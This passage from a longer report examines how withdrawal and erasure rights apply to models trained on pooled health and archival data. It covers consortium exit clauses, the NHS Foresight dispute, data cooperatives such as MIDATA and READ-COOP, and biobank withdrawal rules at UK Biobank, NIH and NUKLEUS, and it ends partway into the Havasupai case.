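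| Removal at the next scheduled retraining | It has to wait | Possibly a full retraining, and some accuracy | Removal comes late but can be exact |
| The leaver keeps a frozen copy | It maintains an ageing model alone | They lose control of a copy that learned from their records | One more organisation holds the model |
| The model is retired | It loses the model too | They lose the model and what they spent on it | Nobody uses the model, and current patients lose its help |

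The first clause is the easiest to carry out, and a consortium with no written terms on leaving will probably end up following it. It suits a party that leaves for practical reasons, such as a shortage of staff, but offers little to one that leaves on principle. Those who stay lose nothing at first but may be worse off later, because the model will slowly become out of date for patients like the leaver's as treatments and populations change.

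The cost of the second clause depends on whether the consortium would have retrained the model anyway. Suppose training the delirium model cost €100,000 in computing, and each hospital paid in proportion to its records. A paid €40,000, B €30,000, C €15,000, D €10,000 and E €5,000. If A leaves and the others must retrain just to remove its records, they spend another €60,000, and B alone pays €30,000 for a decision it opposed. If the hospitals already retrain from scratch every January, removing A costs them no extra computing, and they lose only the accuracy that A's records would have added. Chen and Shu's simulated hospitals lost little when one of them left, but losing a party with 40 per cent of the records would probably reduce accuracy more.

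The second clause works only if it requires training from scratch and sets a firm date. Many operators update a model by training the existing version further. A "scheduled retraining" of that kind would not remove A's influence, which is already in the starting parameters. Without a firm date, the others can postpone the run for as long as they prefer the old model. Even with one, if the run happens every January, a hospital that leaves in February waits eleven months. That may be acceptable between hospitals, but the GDPR requires them to act on a patient's valid erasure request within one to three months, so they would need a quicker route for those requests.

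A frozen copy answers a different complaint, that the leaver helped to build the model and should not lose the use of it. DESCA partly addresses this, since a hospital that leaves on good terms has access only to results from before its departure. The other hospitals may reasonably object, because the copy was trained on their patients' data too and they can no longer see how the leaver uses it. If a patient of B later obtains erasure and the model contains personal data, B must also inform A, which may have no partners left to retrain with. The leaver could also compare its copy with later versions to learn about the patients who remain. A clause could reduce these risks by limiting the copy to patient care, setting an expiry date and cutting off the leaver's access to later versions.

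Of the four clauses, only retiring the model satisfies a leaver completely and at once, but it also makes each party's departure a threat to all the others. Hospital E, with 5 per cent of the records, could use that threat to demand better terms on something unrelated. The clause makes most sense for a short pilot, when nobody yet depends on the model, or when the training turns out to have been unlawful for every party. If the model is in daily use, most of the harm falls on patients who had no part in the dispute.

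These clauses can be combined. DESCA roughly joins the first and the third, since the model stays, along with the leaver's contribution, and the leaver keeps limited access. None of these clauses helps a data holder that never signed the agreement. The best-documented dispute over a trained health model in Britain began with such data holders.

### Foresight

Foresight is a generative model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records, from which the health service had removed names and other direct identifiers. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. Ball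 (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the researchers built the model on Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta. They announced the national pilot on 7 May 2025, after trying an earlier version in two London hospital trusts (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025).

NHS England, which then ran the health service in England, kept both the data and the model inside its Secure Data Environment, a closed computing system. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. The researchers had access through a consortium that the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre had brought together to research Covid-19 and its effects. The consortium held a data sharing agreement with NHS England.

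The dispute was about the model's purpose. British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* said that Foresight was restricted to Covid-related research for now, but that it could predict heart attacks, new diagnoses and hospital stays, and that the researchers were exploring how to widen its scope. This could be seen as Covid research, since the pandemic affected every kind of illness and a study of its effects has to cover them all, or as building a general predictor of disease under a permission granted for an emergency.

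Family doctors, known in Britain as GPs, took the second view. Each GP practice is the controller of its own patients' records. The partners in the practice decide how to share the data and are legally responsible for it (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that data collected from GPs for Covid research had been used to train an AI model. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*, the committee wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, said that GPs, as controllers, wanted to be sure nobody used the data "beyond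 its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

NHS England agreed in early June 2025 to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* includes statements from both sides. In Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England defended its handling of the data, saying that only approved researchers could work in the environment, that staff checked any results before they left it, and that the GP Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. ICT&health's *Foresight revolutionaire AI of privacy debacle* reported the GPs' complaint that the consortium had not put this project to a doctors' advisory board before using the data. Both accounts can be true if the group approved a general agreement for Covid research and nobody asked it about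 a generative model.

The security measures were a strong answer to the fear of leaks, but the GPs' objection was about permission. Permission to study one thing does not extend to another, however secure the setting. The researchers had a better argument, which was that complete data is valuable. NHS England stressed that records from the whole population let the model cover minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets miss. A model trained without GP records would also contain little information about illness that never reaches a hospital.

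The pause did not make the model forget anything. NHS England wrote in its case study, last edited on 14 July 2025, that "This research project is currently paused" and that the trained model remains within the secure environment at all times. In principle, the researchers could have chosen a narrower remedy and retrained the model on hospital and vaccination records alone. That would have met the objection about GP data, but it would have required a new run and produced a weaker model. Keeping everything sealed took less work and left both outcomes open. The pause was also easy to arrange because NHS England controlled the only copy of the model and no patient's care depended on it. It would have been much harder in the delirium consortium, which had five copies in daily use.

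Patients had less influence than their doctors. A person in England can file a form with a GP surgery to stop it sharing their record, and can register a national opt-out with NHS England. According to one reader's comment below the Digital Health News report, these apply only to identifiable data, so de-identified records may still go to researchers. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), from the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, is consistent with this comment and complains that the health service works around patients' choices. An opt-out registered in June 2025 also came too late, because the model already existed.

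The group also disputes that de-identified records are anonymous. It says that they remain personal data, that the Information Commissioner's Office agrees, and that the model may itself contain patient data, which nobody can check. If the group is right, keeping the paused model means keeping patients' data, so the question of deleting it remains open even though nobody is using the model.

In August 2026 researchers from the project published a preprint about it, which medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* attacks at length. According to the group, the paper has no results from the model because the team had not asked for any to be checked and released before the pause. The group asks what the claims of success in the 2025 publicity were based on. It also says the preprint contradicts Health Data Research UK, the institute that houses the Data Science Centre, which told the Information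 Commissioner that it made no decisions about access to the data. medConfidential is a hostile critic, and its phrase "paused for breaking the rules" goes further than NHS England's statement, which announced a review and no finding. Its claim that no results were released is more specific and supports NHS England's account in one respect, since it suggests that nothing learned from the records had left the secure environment.

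By late 2026 the dispute had no public resolution. medConfidential reported that the project had still not been submitted for approval and that the investigation report did not seem to be public. In 2026, after lobbying by researchers, a new legal direction allowed the reuse of GP data that the health service had gathered for Covid purposes only. A future version of Foresight might therefore train lawfully on much the same records, though this doesn't show that the 2025 training was lawful. The GPs' position may weaken further. Ali describes a proposal to move control over patient records from clinicians to politicians, which would remove the legal role on which the GPs based their objection.

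## How do data cooperatives decide for their members?

Patients had little influence over Foresight because the law gave control of their records to their doctors. In a data cooperative, people pool their data, or their rights over the data, and govern the pool themselves, usually with one vote each. If 2,000 patients of the five hospitals formed one, it could advise them about the delirium model, negotiate with the hospitals on their behalf, or join the training as a party that contributes data.

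A data trust also gives a group one representative, but its members don't decide by voting. Trustees hold rights over the data on behalf of beneficiaries and owe them a duty of loyalty, which means putting the beneficiaries' interests ahead of their own and those of any company that wants the data. Members of a cooperative who dislike a decision can argue, vote and stand for the board, whereas beneficiaries usually can't give the trustees instructions but can sue them for breaking their duty. European law makes the two arrangements more alike by imposing a duty much like a trustee's on cooperatives.

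### What a vote can and cannot settle

The European Union's *Data Governance Act* (2022) defines data cooperatives as organisations of individuals, one-person businesses, or small and medium-sized firms. Their main task is to help members exercise their rights over data. A cooperative informs members before they consent, lets them discuss which uses would suit them, and negotiates terms on their behalf, but each member still gives their own consent.

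The act's preamble describes rights under the GDPR as personal rights that people cannot waive, and its binding text leaves those rights untouched. So if 1,990 of the 2,000 patients vote to keep everybody's records in the delirium model for five years, the other ten can still withdraw their consent and request erasure, subject to the usual exceptions. A membership clause waiving these rights would have no effect. An exit fee would also be risky, because the GDPR's preamble says consent isn't freely given if a person can't withdraw it without detriment.

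The same principle limits votes on deletion. A cooperative can't follow the romance guild's approach and send GDPR erasure requests for members who voted against doing so, because the right to make each request belongs to the person concerned. It needs each member's authorization first. A majority vote does allow it to stop negotiating with a company or advise everyone to leave.

Majorities have more power over data that are not about people. A small manufacturer that pools readings from its machines has no right to erasure under the GDPR, so a cooperative's rules could bind it more tightly than they could bind an individual. The act requires a cooperative that collects such firms' permissions electronically to give them a way to withdraw permission, but it has no rule on models trained before they withdraw it.

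A cooperative must also notify a national authority before it starts, keep a log of its activity, and offer tools for withdrawing consent if it offers tools for giving it. When it helps members exercise their rights, it must act in their best interest. The preamble calls this a fiduciary duty, meaning the kind of loyalty a trustee owes. If the cooperative becomes insolvent, members must still be able to retrieve any data it stores and exercise their rights.

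Such a cooperative may use the data it handles only to make them available to others, which seems to rule out training its own model on them. Another organisation will normally train the model and hold its parameters, so the cooperative's power over what the model must forget depends on its contract with that organisation.

The five hospitals could not register their own consortium under these rules. Most hospitals are too large to count as medium-sized firms, and the act excludes closed groups of organisations that share data under a contract. Their patients could form a data cooperative, but the hospitals would still need an agreement like DESCA's.

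### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Data Governance Act of 2022 remains in force, but the Digital Omnibus would fold it into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The compromise text that the Council's presidency circulated in May 2026 would repeal the Data Governance Act and drop its definition of data cooperatives. Cooperatives would count as ordinary data intermediaries, and registration would become voluntary. According to the draft, the current rules impose unnecessary costs and are too strict for intermediaries to find a sustainable financial model.

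Registered intermediaries would still have to act in people's best interest and keep logs. But the draft doesn't require them to provide tools for withdrawing consent or safeguards in case of insolvency, both of which matter to people who leave. Members would lose little without the first requirement, because the GDPR already says that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The lack of insolvency safeguards is more serious, because the GDPR doesn't oblige a failing intermediary to keep its service running while people collect their data.

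The draft would also let larger intermediaries offer other services that their clients explicitly request, as long as they use the data only for the requested service. Small intermediaries would be exempt from the conditions on these services. This might allow a cooperative to train a model at its members' request. It would then receive erasure requests from members and have to decide whether to retrain a model that the others use.

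In *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects to the weaker regime. Mandatory registration was supposed to create a trust label backed by enforceable obligations, and EDRi fears that the trust will become nominal. The objection is strong for a new cooperative that asks strangers for health records, although the label is useless if its requirements stop anyone from founding a cooperative.

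The final rules may differ from the draft, which is five months older than the governments' agreed position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports new rules on data intermediation in the text that two parliamentary committees negotiated.

### MIDATA

MIDATA is a non-profit cooperative in Zürich. People store health, education and other personal data in accounts on its platform and can share that data, for example with researchers. The onlineinfo.ch company listing *MIDATA Genossenschaft* showed it as active in June 2026.

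Under the statutes of MIDATA (2019), each account holder decides individually what data to share and with whom. Account holders don't vote on this, so a majority can't release the records of someone who refuses. They can also export their data, delete them from the platform or close their accounts. Researchers need a person's express and informed consent even for anonymised data, which goes beyond what the GDPR requires.

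Each MIDATA member has one vote in the general assembly, which elects the board and auditors, approves the accounts, amends the statutes and can close the cooperative. The board sets the terms on which the cooperative earns money from the reuse of data. A data ethics council of three to seven people, elected by the assembly and barred from sitting on the board, reviews services and research projects. It can only make recommendations, but if the board ignores them, the council can call an extraordinary assembly.

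Membership in MIDATA costs 40 Swiss francs and is open to people who live in Switzerland. Because nobody has to join to open an account, people can have data on the platform without a vote. Members who delete all their data remain members and can still vote. Somebody who moves abroad loses their membership, but the statutes don't make residence a condition for keeping an account. MIDATA's *Become a member* encourages people to join so that they can take part in governance.

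Leaving the MIDATA cooperative and removing one's data are separate acts. A member can resign at the end of a year with three months' notice and doesn't get the 40 francs back. An account holder can delete data at any time, but only from the platform. The statutes have no rule for models that researchers have already trained, so the person would have to rely on the terms of the original consent and on data protection law. If MIDATA closed, it would invite people to export their data and then delete what remained on the platform, but any trained model would stay with whoever held it.

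Salus Coop, a health data cooperative founded in Barcelona in 2017, sets out its collective choice in a licence. Researchers may use members' data only for health research and must make the results freely available, and members can cancel access at any time. The licence also requires researchers to work with anonymised data, which protects members but weakens their right to cancel, because a researcher who can't tell which record belongs to a member can't remove it from a dataset, let alone a model.

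### READ-COOP

READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Innsbruck, runs Transkribus, a platform that turns images of old handwriting into text. Users can train recognition models on pages they have transcribed by hand and share the models with others. The cooperative's membership, which includes institutions and individuals, grew from just over 30 in 2019 to 237 in 35 countries by December 2024, according to *READ-COOP and Transkribus*.

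READ-COOP's members vote on strategy and policies at the annual general meeting (READ-COOP, *Become a member & co-owner of Transkribus*). A board runs the cooperative, but the meeting has the final say. READ-COOP is a European Cooperative Society, a legal form with EU-wide rules. Each member of such a society generally has one vote, although the rules sometimes allow votes to be weighted by how much business a member does with it (European Commission, *European Cooperative Society*).

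Under READ-COOP's *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE* (2022), an individual member must hold at least one share of €250 and an institution at least four. A member that resigns must give one financial year's notice. It then gets back its share capital, minus its part of any accumulated losses, but has no claim on the cooperative's reserves or other assets.

Suppose the cooperative's financial year is the calendar year and an archive with four shares gives notice in June 2026. Its membership ends at the end of December 2027. The €1,000 becomes due six months after members approve the 2027 accounts, so probably late in 2028. The archive could leave sooner by transferring its shares to another member, if the board agreed. The statutes' article on leaving doesn't mention recognition models. If the archive's transcriptions helped train a model that the cooperative owns, that model would be among the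 assets the archive has no claim on.

The GDPR would rarely help the archive because most of the letter writers are long dead. An archive that regrets sharing its transcriptions may therefore have weaker rights than a patient who shared one blood test.

| | MIDATA | READ-COOP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | People living in Switzerland, with rare exceptions | People and institutions |
| What members vote on | Statutes, board, auditors, accounts and closure | Strategy and policies, with the final say over the board |
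| What a leaving member gets back | No money; data exportable at any time | Share capital, minus losses |
| Rule in the statutes on leaving and trained models | None | None |

### Why members might decide together

Data cooperatives decide collectively mainly because it gives their members bargaining power. Suppose a company wants 10,000 members' records and needs at least 8,000 for a useful model. It can ignore one member who threatens to refuse, but the project fails if 2,500 refuse together. A cooperative that can organise such a refusal could ask for a better exit clause, such as retraining from scratch every January without the records of anyone who has left.

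But the cooperative can't promise that its members will stay. The company may insist on paying only for records that remain in the pool, or ask for a guaranteed minimum. If the cooperative guarantees 8,000 records and 2,100 members later withdraw, it has 7,900 left and owes compensation. The remaining members then pay because others used a right that nobody could have bargained away. Paying per remaining record avoids this.

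A cooperative's threat to pull out is stronger before training than after it. Once a model exists, removing a fraction of its training data may do little damage, as happened with Chen and Shu's simulated hospitals. A cooperative therefore has the most influence if it refuses to contribute until the terms are right, or if its members' data are hard to replace, as with patients who share a rare disease.

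The other reason to decide as a group is that one person's privacy depends partly on what others do. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 members share their medical records with an insurer, which learns that people in certain jobs and districts make more claims. The insurer knows where the other 1,000 live and work, so it can charge more to those who fit the pattern. Refusing kept their records private but didn't protect them from the inference. A group decision to refuse insurers could have protected them, if the insurer couldn't recruit the same people elsewhere.

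European Union lawmakers listed, among a data cooperative's possible aims, resolving disagreements over data that relate to several members. A genetic test, for example, also reveals something about a person's brothers and sisters. MIDATA's statutes provide no way to resolve such disagreements. They give each account holder exclusive control over their data, so a woman can share her genetic data even if her brother, also a member, objects. He could take the matter to the ethics council, but it can only advise.

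Individual consent is also demanding. Few patients could judge whether a contract's "scheduled retraining" really starts from scratch, but a cooperative can pay one lawyer to read it for all of them. Good advice is probably the least controversial benefit of a cooperative, because members can still decide for themselves.

### When few members vote

There is little public evidence on turnout at data cooperatives, but MIDATA's rules would allow a small number of members to decide for the rest. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, changes to the statutes need two-thirds, and there is no minimum attendance. If a cooperative with these rules had 5,000 members and 100 voted at the assembly, 51 could elect a board and 67 could change the statutes. Members could call an extraordinary assembly only if 500 of them, or 10 per cent, supported it. Once MIDATA has more than 300 members,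 it can hold a written ballot instead of an assembly, which may bring in members who can't attend.

Low turnout does limited harm at MIDATA because a majority of the few who vote can't release anyone's data. It matters more where members vote on how to use the shared model. READ-COOP may be less affected than a cooperative of private individuals would be, because it is small and many of its members are institutions that can send staff to a meeting.

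### When the majority prevails

If READ-COOP's general meeting changes the statutes in a way that increases members' obligations, those who voted against the change may resign within two months. A decision to license a shared model to a company might not increase anyone's obligations. In that case, an archive that objected would have to wait out the ordinary notice period, and its earlier contribution could stay in the model.

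A cooperative could protect such members better by leaving their data out of the next model it trains from scratch, but this wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the existing model.

### When leaders protect the pool

A cooperative's leaders may want to keep the pool large even when some members would be better off leaving. MIDATA relies partly on income from the reuse of data, so it has a financial reason to want members to consent. Its statutes reduce the danger by forbidding dividends and any reward to account holders for sharing, which removes the individual's temptation to sell, but the organisation still needs income. The Data Governance Act's preamble also warns against business models that encourage people to share more than is in their interest.

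READ-COOP has a different incentive because it earns money from service fees as well as members' contributions. It can lose some transcriptions and still earn fees as long as people keep using the platform, though better models presumably attract more users. If a cooperative that negotiates over health data had an income that didn't depend on how many people consent, its advice about leaving would be easier to trust.

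The leaders also have some control over who votes. MIDATA's board can reject an applicant without giving reasons and can immediately expel a member who acts against the cooperative's interests, though the member may appeal to the next general assembly. READ-COOP's board may expel a member whose conduct is incompatible with the cooperative's interests, but it must first hear the member and give its reasons, and the general meeting can overturn the decision. A member who campaigned for a mass withdrawal could plausibly be accused of acting against the cooperative's interests, since a successful campaign would hurt it.

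A member expelled from MIDATA would lose the vote but keep the right to delete their data from the platform, because that right comes with the account. A patients' cooperative that joined the delirium consortium could adopt the same rule and add another, that organising a lawful withdrawal is never a ground for expulsion. It could also appoint someone other than the board to advise members who are thinking of leaving, since the board would have to explain the smaller pool of data to the five hospitals.

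## How have research biobanks handled withdrawal?

A research biobank stores blood, tissue and health records and supplies them to many research projects over many years. People were withdrawing from biobanks long before anyone trained a large model on biobank data, so biobanks have had to decide what one person can take out of a resource that others still use. Usually, a person who withdraws can stop new uses of their samples and data but can't undo past ones.

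### Why it is harder to leave a biobank than a trial

*The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces the right to withdraw to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. The Code let people end an experiment only if continuing seemed impossible to them. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki later let them withdraw at any time without reprisal. Under a 2003 UNESCO declaration on genetic data, custodians should also handle the data and samples of people who withdrew as those people wished. International guidelines for epidemiological research gave participants less control in 2009. Researchers had to stop collecting new data from people who withdrew, but could keep what they had already stored if they had said so at the outset.

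Melham and colleagues think the retreat reflects how biobanks work. A trial participant leaves by stopping the drug, even if the FDA's rule keeps their earlier data in the study. A biobank donor has no ongoing treatment to stop. The donor gave a sample once, never meets the researchers, and has in effect agreed to let the biobank choose the projects. The biobank has no end date, and researchers copy the data, combine them with other people's, and publish totals from which no one can separate a single donor's contribution.

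One study compared the rules of five biobanks. When a participant withdraws, CARTaGENE in Canada closes their data to new researchers, but current and completed studies keep what they have. LifeGene in Sweden keeps a minimal record of each person who withdraws, partly to avoid contacting them again by mistake. HUNT in Norway deletes the data and destroys the samples but lets ongoing projects keep their de-identified copies, because its partners need to know that they can finish what they start. The opt-out in the European Health Data Space leaves existing permits untouched for much the same reason.

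Melham and colleagues accept these limits if donors hear about them before joining. They want biobanks to offer more specific choices and let people return after a pause. This works well for choices such as how often a biobank may write to someone. It works less well for a trained model, because a patient's two-year pause would either require retraining or, more likely, have no effect until the next version.

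### UK Biobank's three routes

UK Biobank holds data and samples from about 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. UK Biobank offers them three ways to leave.

| Route | Contact with the participant | New health records | Existing data and samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | UK Biobank goes on collecting them | Researchers go on using them |
| No further access | Stops | Collection stops | Researchers go on using them |
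| No further use | Stops | Collection stops | UK Biobank destroys them |

According to Melham and colleagues, UK Biobank warned its volunteers that even under the third route, it might not be able to trace every remnant of a sample it had sent out, would keep some information for audit, and couldn't remove their data from finished analyses.

Few people have left UK Biobank. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) counts about 2,000 participants who withdrew fully, or 0.4 per cent of the volunteers, and about 10,000 who asked for no more contact. Another 57,000 have died.

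For years a withdrawal reached researchers only as an instruction to delete a record from their own copies. Most of them now work on a cloud platform run by the company DNAnexus, where the custodian can do more than ask. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes the procedure, which was voluntary from October 2025 and compulsory from 1 April 2026:

1. DNAnexus gives researchers at least two weeks' notice by email.
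2. On the day, they lose access to the database and to any shared file that contained the person who withdrew.
3. To get these back, they have to accept an updated version without that person. The whole process takes one or two days.

This is a good mechanism because researchers who ignore it can't continue. But it updates only the files and database that UK Biobank supplied. The procedure has no step for models that researchers have already trained, so those models keep whatever they learned from a participant who withdrew.

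### Who keeps the weights

UK Biobank sets out its rules on models in a separate document, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*. A researcher who trains a model on participants' records owns its design and parameters, but must return the parameters to UK Biobank, which can share them with other approved researchers as it does with other results.

UK Biobank also lets researchers give a trained model to outsiders, provided the model cannot retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent ones, or otherwise substitute for access to the data. It treats a model that can do any of these as a copy of the data, which researchers may not share. It forbids researchers to put participants' records into publicly available generative models, including by posting them on a website where a developer might collect them.

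The researcher decides whether the model meets the condition, but a researcher who wants to publish has an interest in finding that it does. The Oversight Committee seems more concerned. It sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' records, and wants a faster review of the question.

The withdrawal rules don't cover models that have already been trained. If a volunteer chooses "no further use" in May, UK Biobank destroys the record, but it can still give a new research team model parameters trained on it in April. One could defend this by treating the parameters as a finished analysis, which volunteers knew they couldn't undo. That defence is reasonable for a small model that predicts heart attacks from a few measurements, but weaker for a large generative model, which a new team would run and adapt rather than read, and which may have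 memorised data about unusual patients.

Other custodians are stricter. UK LLC, a secure environment for data from long-running British population studies, doesn't let researchers take any AI model out. This keeps every copy under the custodian's control, but it also prevents hospitals from using the models.

### The American rule: delete the model when the project ends

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research and controls access to large collections of human genomic data. Researchers apply for access for a particular project and sign an agreement not to pass the data on. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, an NIH notice of 28 March 2025, applies this agreement to generative models. NIH counts a generative model trained on the data, including its parameters, as a "data derivative", so the limits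 on the data also cover the model. Researchers may train one if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes.

UK Biobank collects model weights for reuse, while NIH requires researchers to delete them along with the data. The NIH rule helps participants who withdraw. NIH doesn't recall data it has already released to approved researchers, but deleting a model at the end of the project also removes the traces of a participant's data, without anyone having to find them.

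The deletion may come late, though. Suppose two universities train a model together, one with approval until the end of 2026 and the other until the end of 2028. The first must delete its copy in 2026, but a donor who withdrew that year would stay in the second university's copy for two more years, or longer if it renewed its project, which the notice expressly allows. The rule also burdens everyone else. If doctors had come to rely on the model, they would lose it on a date set by a research grant, whether or not anyone had objected or their patients still needed it.

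NIH's limits cover only generative models, so they would not apply to a model like the five hospitals' delirium predictor, which gives a risk score. They also may not last, since NIH called them a temporary pause in a request for comments that asked how researchers could safely keep and share such models. In December 2025, NIH proposed broader changes to its genomic data policy (NIH, 2025).

### What people ask for when they leave

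NUKLEUS is a German platform that manages data for three studies of Covid-19 patients, with more than 70 hospitals and practices taking part. In *Managing withdrawals and exclusions of study participants in COVID-19-research by NUKLEUS*, Valentin, Rau and colleagues (2025) describe how the platform processes withdrawals and how many it has received.

A patient can withdraw by telling the study centre or sending an email. The centre explains the options, and the request goes to a trusted third party, an independent office at the University Medicine Greifswald that manages consent for all patients. That office coordinates the other custodians, because Göttingen keeps the clinical data, the Charité hospital in Berlin keeps the scans, and a separate system tracks the samples. For a complete withdrawal, each custodian deletes its data and the study centre destroys the samples.

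By 30 September 2024 the three studies had recruited 6,996 adults. The first covered patients from all kinds of practices and hospitals, the second covered severely ill hospital patients, and the third examined people months after their infection.

| Type of departure | All settings | Severely ill | Months after infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more samples | 6 | 2 | Not offered | 8 |
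| No more contact or samples | 104 | 67 | Not offered | 171 |
| Delete identifying details only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Delete everything | 44 | 7 | 1 | 52 |
| Excluded by the study | 15 | 28 | 1 | 44 |
| All participants | 2,619 | 744 | 3,633 | 6,996 |

Not counting exclusions, 234 people withdrew, and 182 (78 per cent) left their medical data in the study. Only 52, about one participant in 135, wanted everything deleted. The severely ill withdrew most often, probably because their study demanded the most examinations, but nearly all of them only wanted to be left alone and did not ask for deletion.

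These figures suggest that many people who "withdraw" do not object to the use of their data. The figures also depend on the options patients were offered. Patients in NUKLEUS had agreed to separate modules, for example on sending coded data to countries outside the EU, but they could separately cancel only the modules on further contact and further samples. Cancelling any other module required complete withdrawal, so a patient who objected only to the transfers abroad had to accept them or give up the whole contribution. Valentin and colleagues explain that separate cancellations would have taken too much administration, and they say they designed the options to keep as much data as possible.

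Like a biobank, a consortium that trains models would have to decide which withdrawal options to offer. If patients can only accept every use of their records or have them erased, some who object only to AI training will choose erasure, and researchers will lose records they could have kept for other purposes.

### When the copies have already left

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found three listings that seemed to offer participants' records, without names or addresses. One described data on all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

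UK Biobank traced the material well. In one case, a screenshot showing some coded identifiers was enough to link a listing to an approved project. In two cases, the lead researcher at a Chinese hospital reported that an unregistered person had used a colleague's account and exported the data. UK Biobank had less success getting the data back. The Oversight Committee admits that its account relies heavily on what the institutions said, which UK Biobank had little chance to check. For example, UK Biobank had to rely on one hospital's statement that it had inspected all of the culprit's storage devices.

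The older copies are a bigger problem for anyone who withdraws. Until 2024, approved researchers could download records to their own computers and had to delete them when their projects ended. The committee counts about 1,500 institutions that had this permission. About 700 institutions whose agreements have expired haven't confirmed that they deleted the data, so the records of a volunteer who chose "no further use" in 2020 may still be on some of their computers. Researchers have also accidentally posted records on public code-sharing sites along with their analysis code. UK Biobank gets such files removed, but it can't know who copied them before then.

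News of the listings led 276 people to ask to withdraw by 22 May. Of these, 158 had confirmed their withdrawal, most of them choosing "no further use", and 9 had changed their minds after speaking to staff. The other 109 had received more information and hadn't yet decided. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to 166 withdrawals, so even an actual exposure didn't lead to mass withdrawal. Withdrawing stopped future uses of people's data but didn't affect the exported files that had alarmed them.

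UK Biobank's strongest tool is its control over future access. It closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, and *UKB-RAP*, the chief executive's notice to researchers (Collins, 2026), made readmission conditional on confirming deletion for every finished project. This should work on a university that needs the data for its next study, but it does little to an institution that has lost interest. UK Biobank also gave up this leverage over the hospitals it banned, since they have no access left to lose. The committee also wants audits, which the agreements allow.

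In October Collins announced that an independent security company had found the platform satisfactory. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November that UK Biobank was still waiting for government approval to reopen it. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December session on the staged reopening. At first, researchers won't be able to download even their results. Later, staff and eventually software will check each file before it leaves the platform.

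Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that custodians have relied too much on vetting people before they get access and should supervise them for as long as they hold data. Withdrawal strengthens this argument, because a custodian can only keep a promise of "no further use" if it knows who still has a copy. Model weights would be harder to supervise than records. A leaked table of patients contains codes that point to one project, but if five hospitals hold identical copies of a model, a leaked copy doesn't reveal which hospital it came from.

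### Can participants take their samples elsewhere?

All these rules concern people who want a custodian to stop. In *Washington University v. Catalona*, participants wanted their samples moved.

William Catalona, a prostate cancer surgeon, had helped build a large collection of blood and tissue at Washington University in St. Louis, where more than 30,000 people had enrolled in prostate cancer studies. In 2003 he moved to Northwestern University. He sent participants a form telling Washington University to release their samples to him, and about 6,000 signed it. Washington University sued to establish that it owned the collection, and several participants joined the case on Catalona's side.

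The participants argued that they had entrusted their samples to a doctor they knew, and that the right to leave a study should include the right to take their tissue with them. The university replied that it had paid for the collection, ran it and was legally responsible for it, and that no archive could function if donors could move their samples whenever a scientist changed jobs. A federal trial court ruled for the university in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2007.

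The courts treated the samples as gifts because participants had signed forms that described a donation and waived claims to the tissue, and had handed it over to the university, which accepted it. The trial court held that the right to withdraw meant participants could decline to give any more. The appeal court agreed that they couldn't have existing samples transferred to someone else, even a researcher they trusted more. Some of the forms did let participants ask for their samples to be destroyed.

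The judgment depended on Missouri's law of gifts and the wording of those forms, so it doesn't settle who controls health records in Europe. Tissue also differs from data because a vial can't be in two cities at once, as records can. If Catalona had won, Washington University would have lost the samples. When an organisation processes data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, the GDPR gives people a limited right to receive the data they provided and pass them to another organisation.

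A jointly trained model reverses the participants' problem. Patients of hospital A could quite easily give copies of their records to a rival consortium, but they would find it hard to remove their influence from the first consortium's model. Large numbers also help participants little when the rules give them no joint standing. Catalona's 6,000 supporters had each signed an individual form, and together their signatures carried no more legal weight than one.

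### The Havasupai Tribe's blood

The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in and around the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. From 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from more than 200 members, who understood that the purpose was to study diabetes, although the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migration. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai's own account, which places their origins in the canyon.

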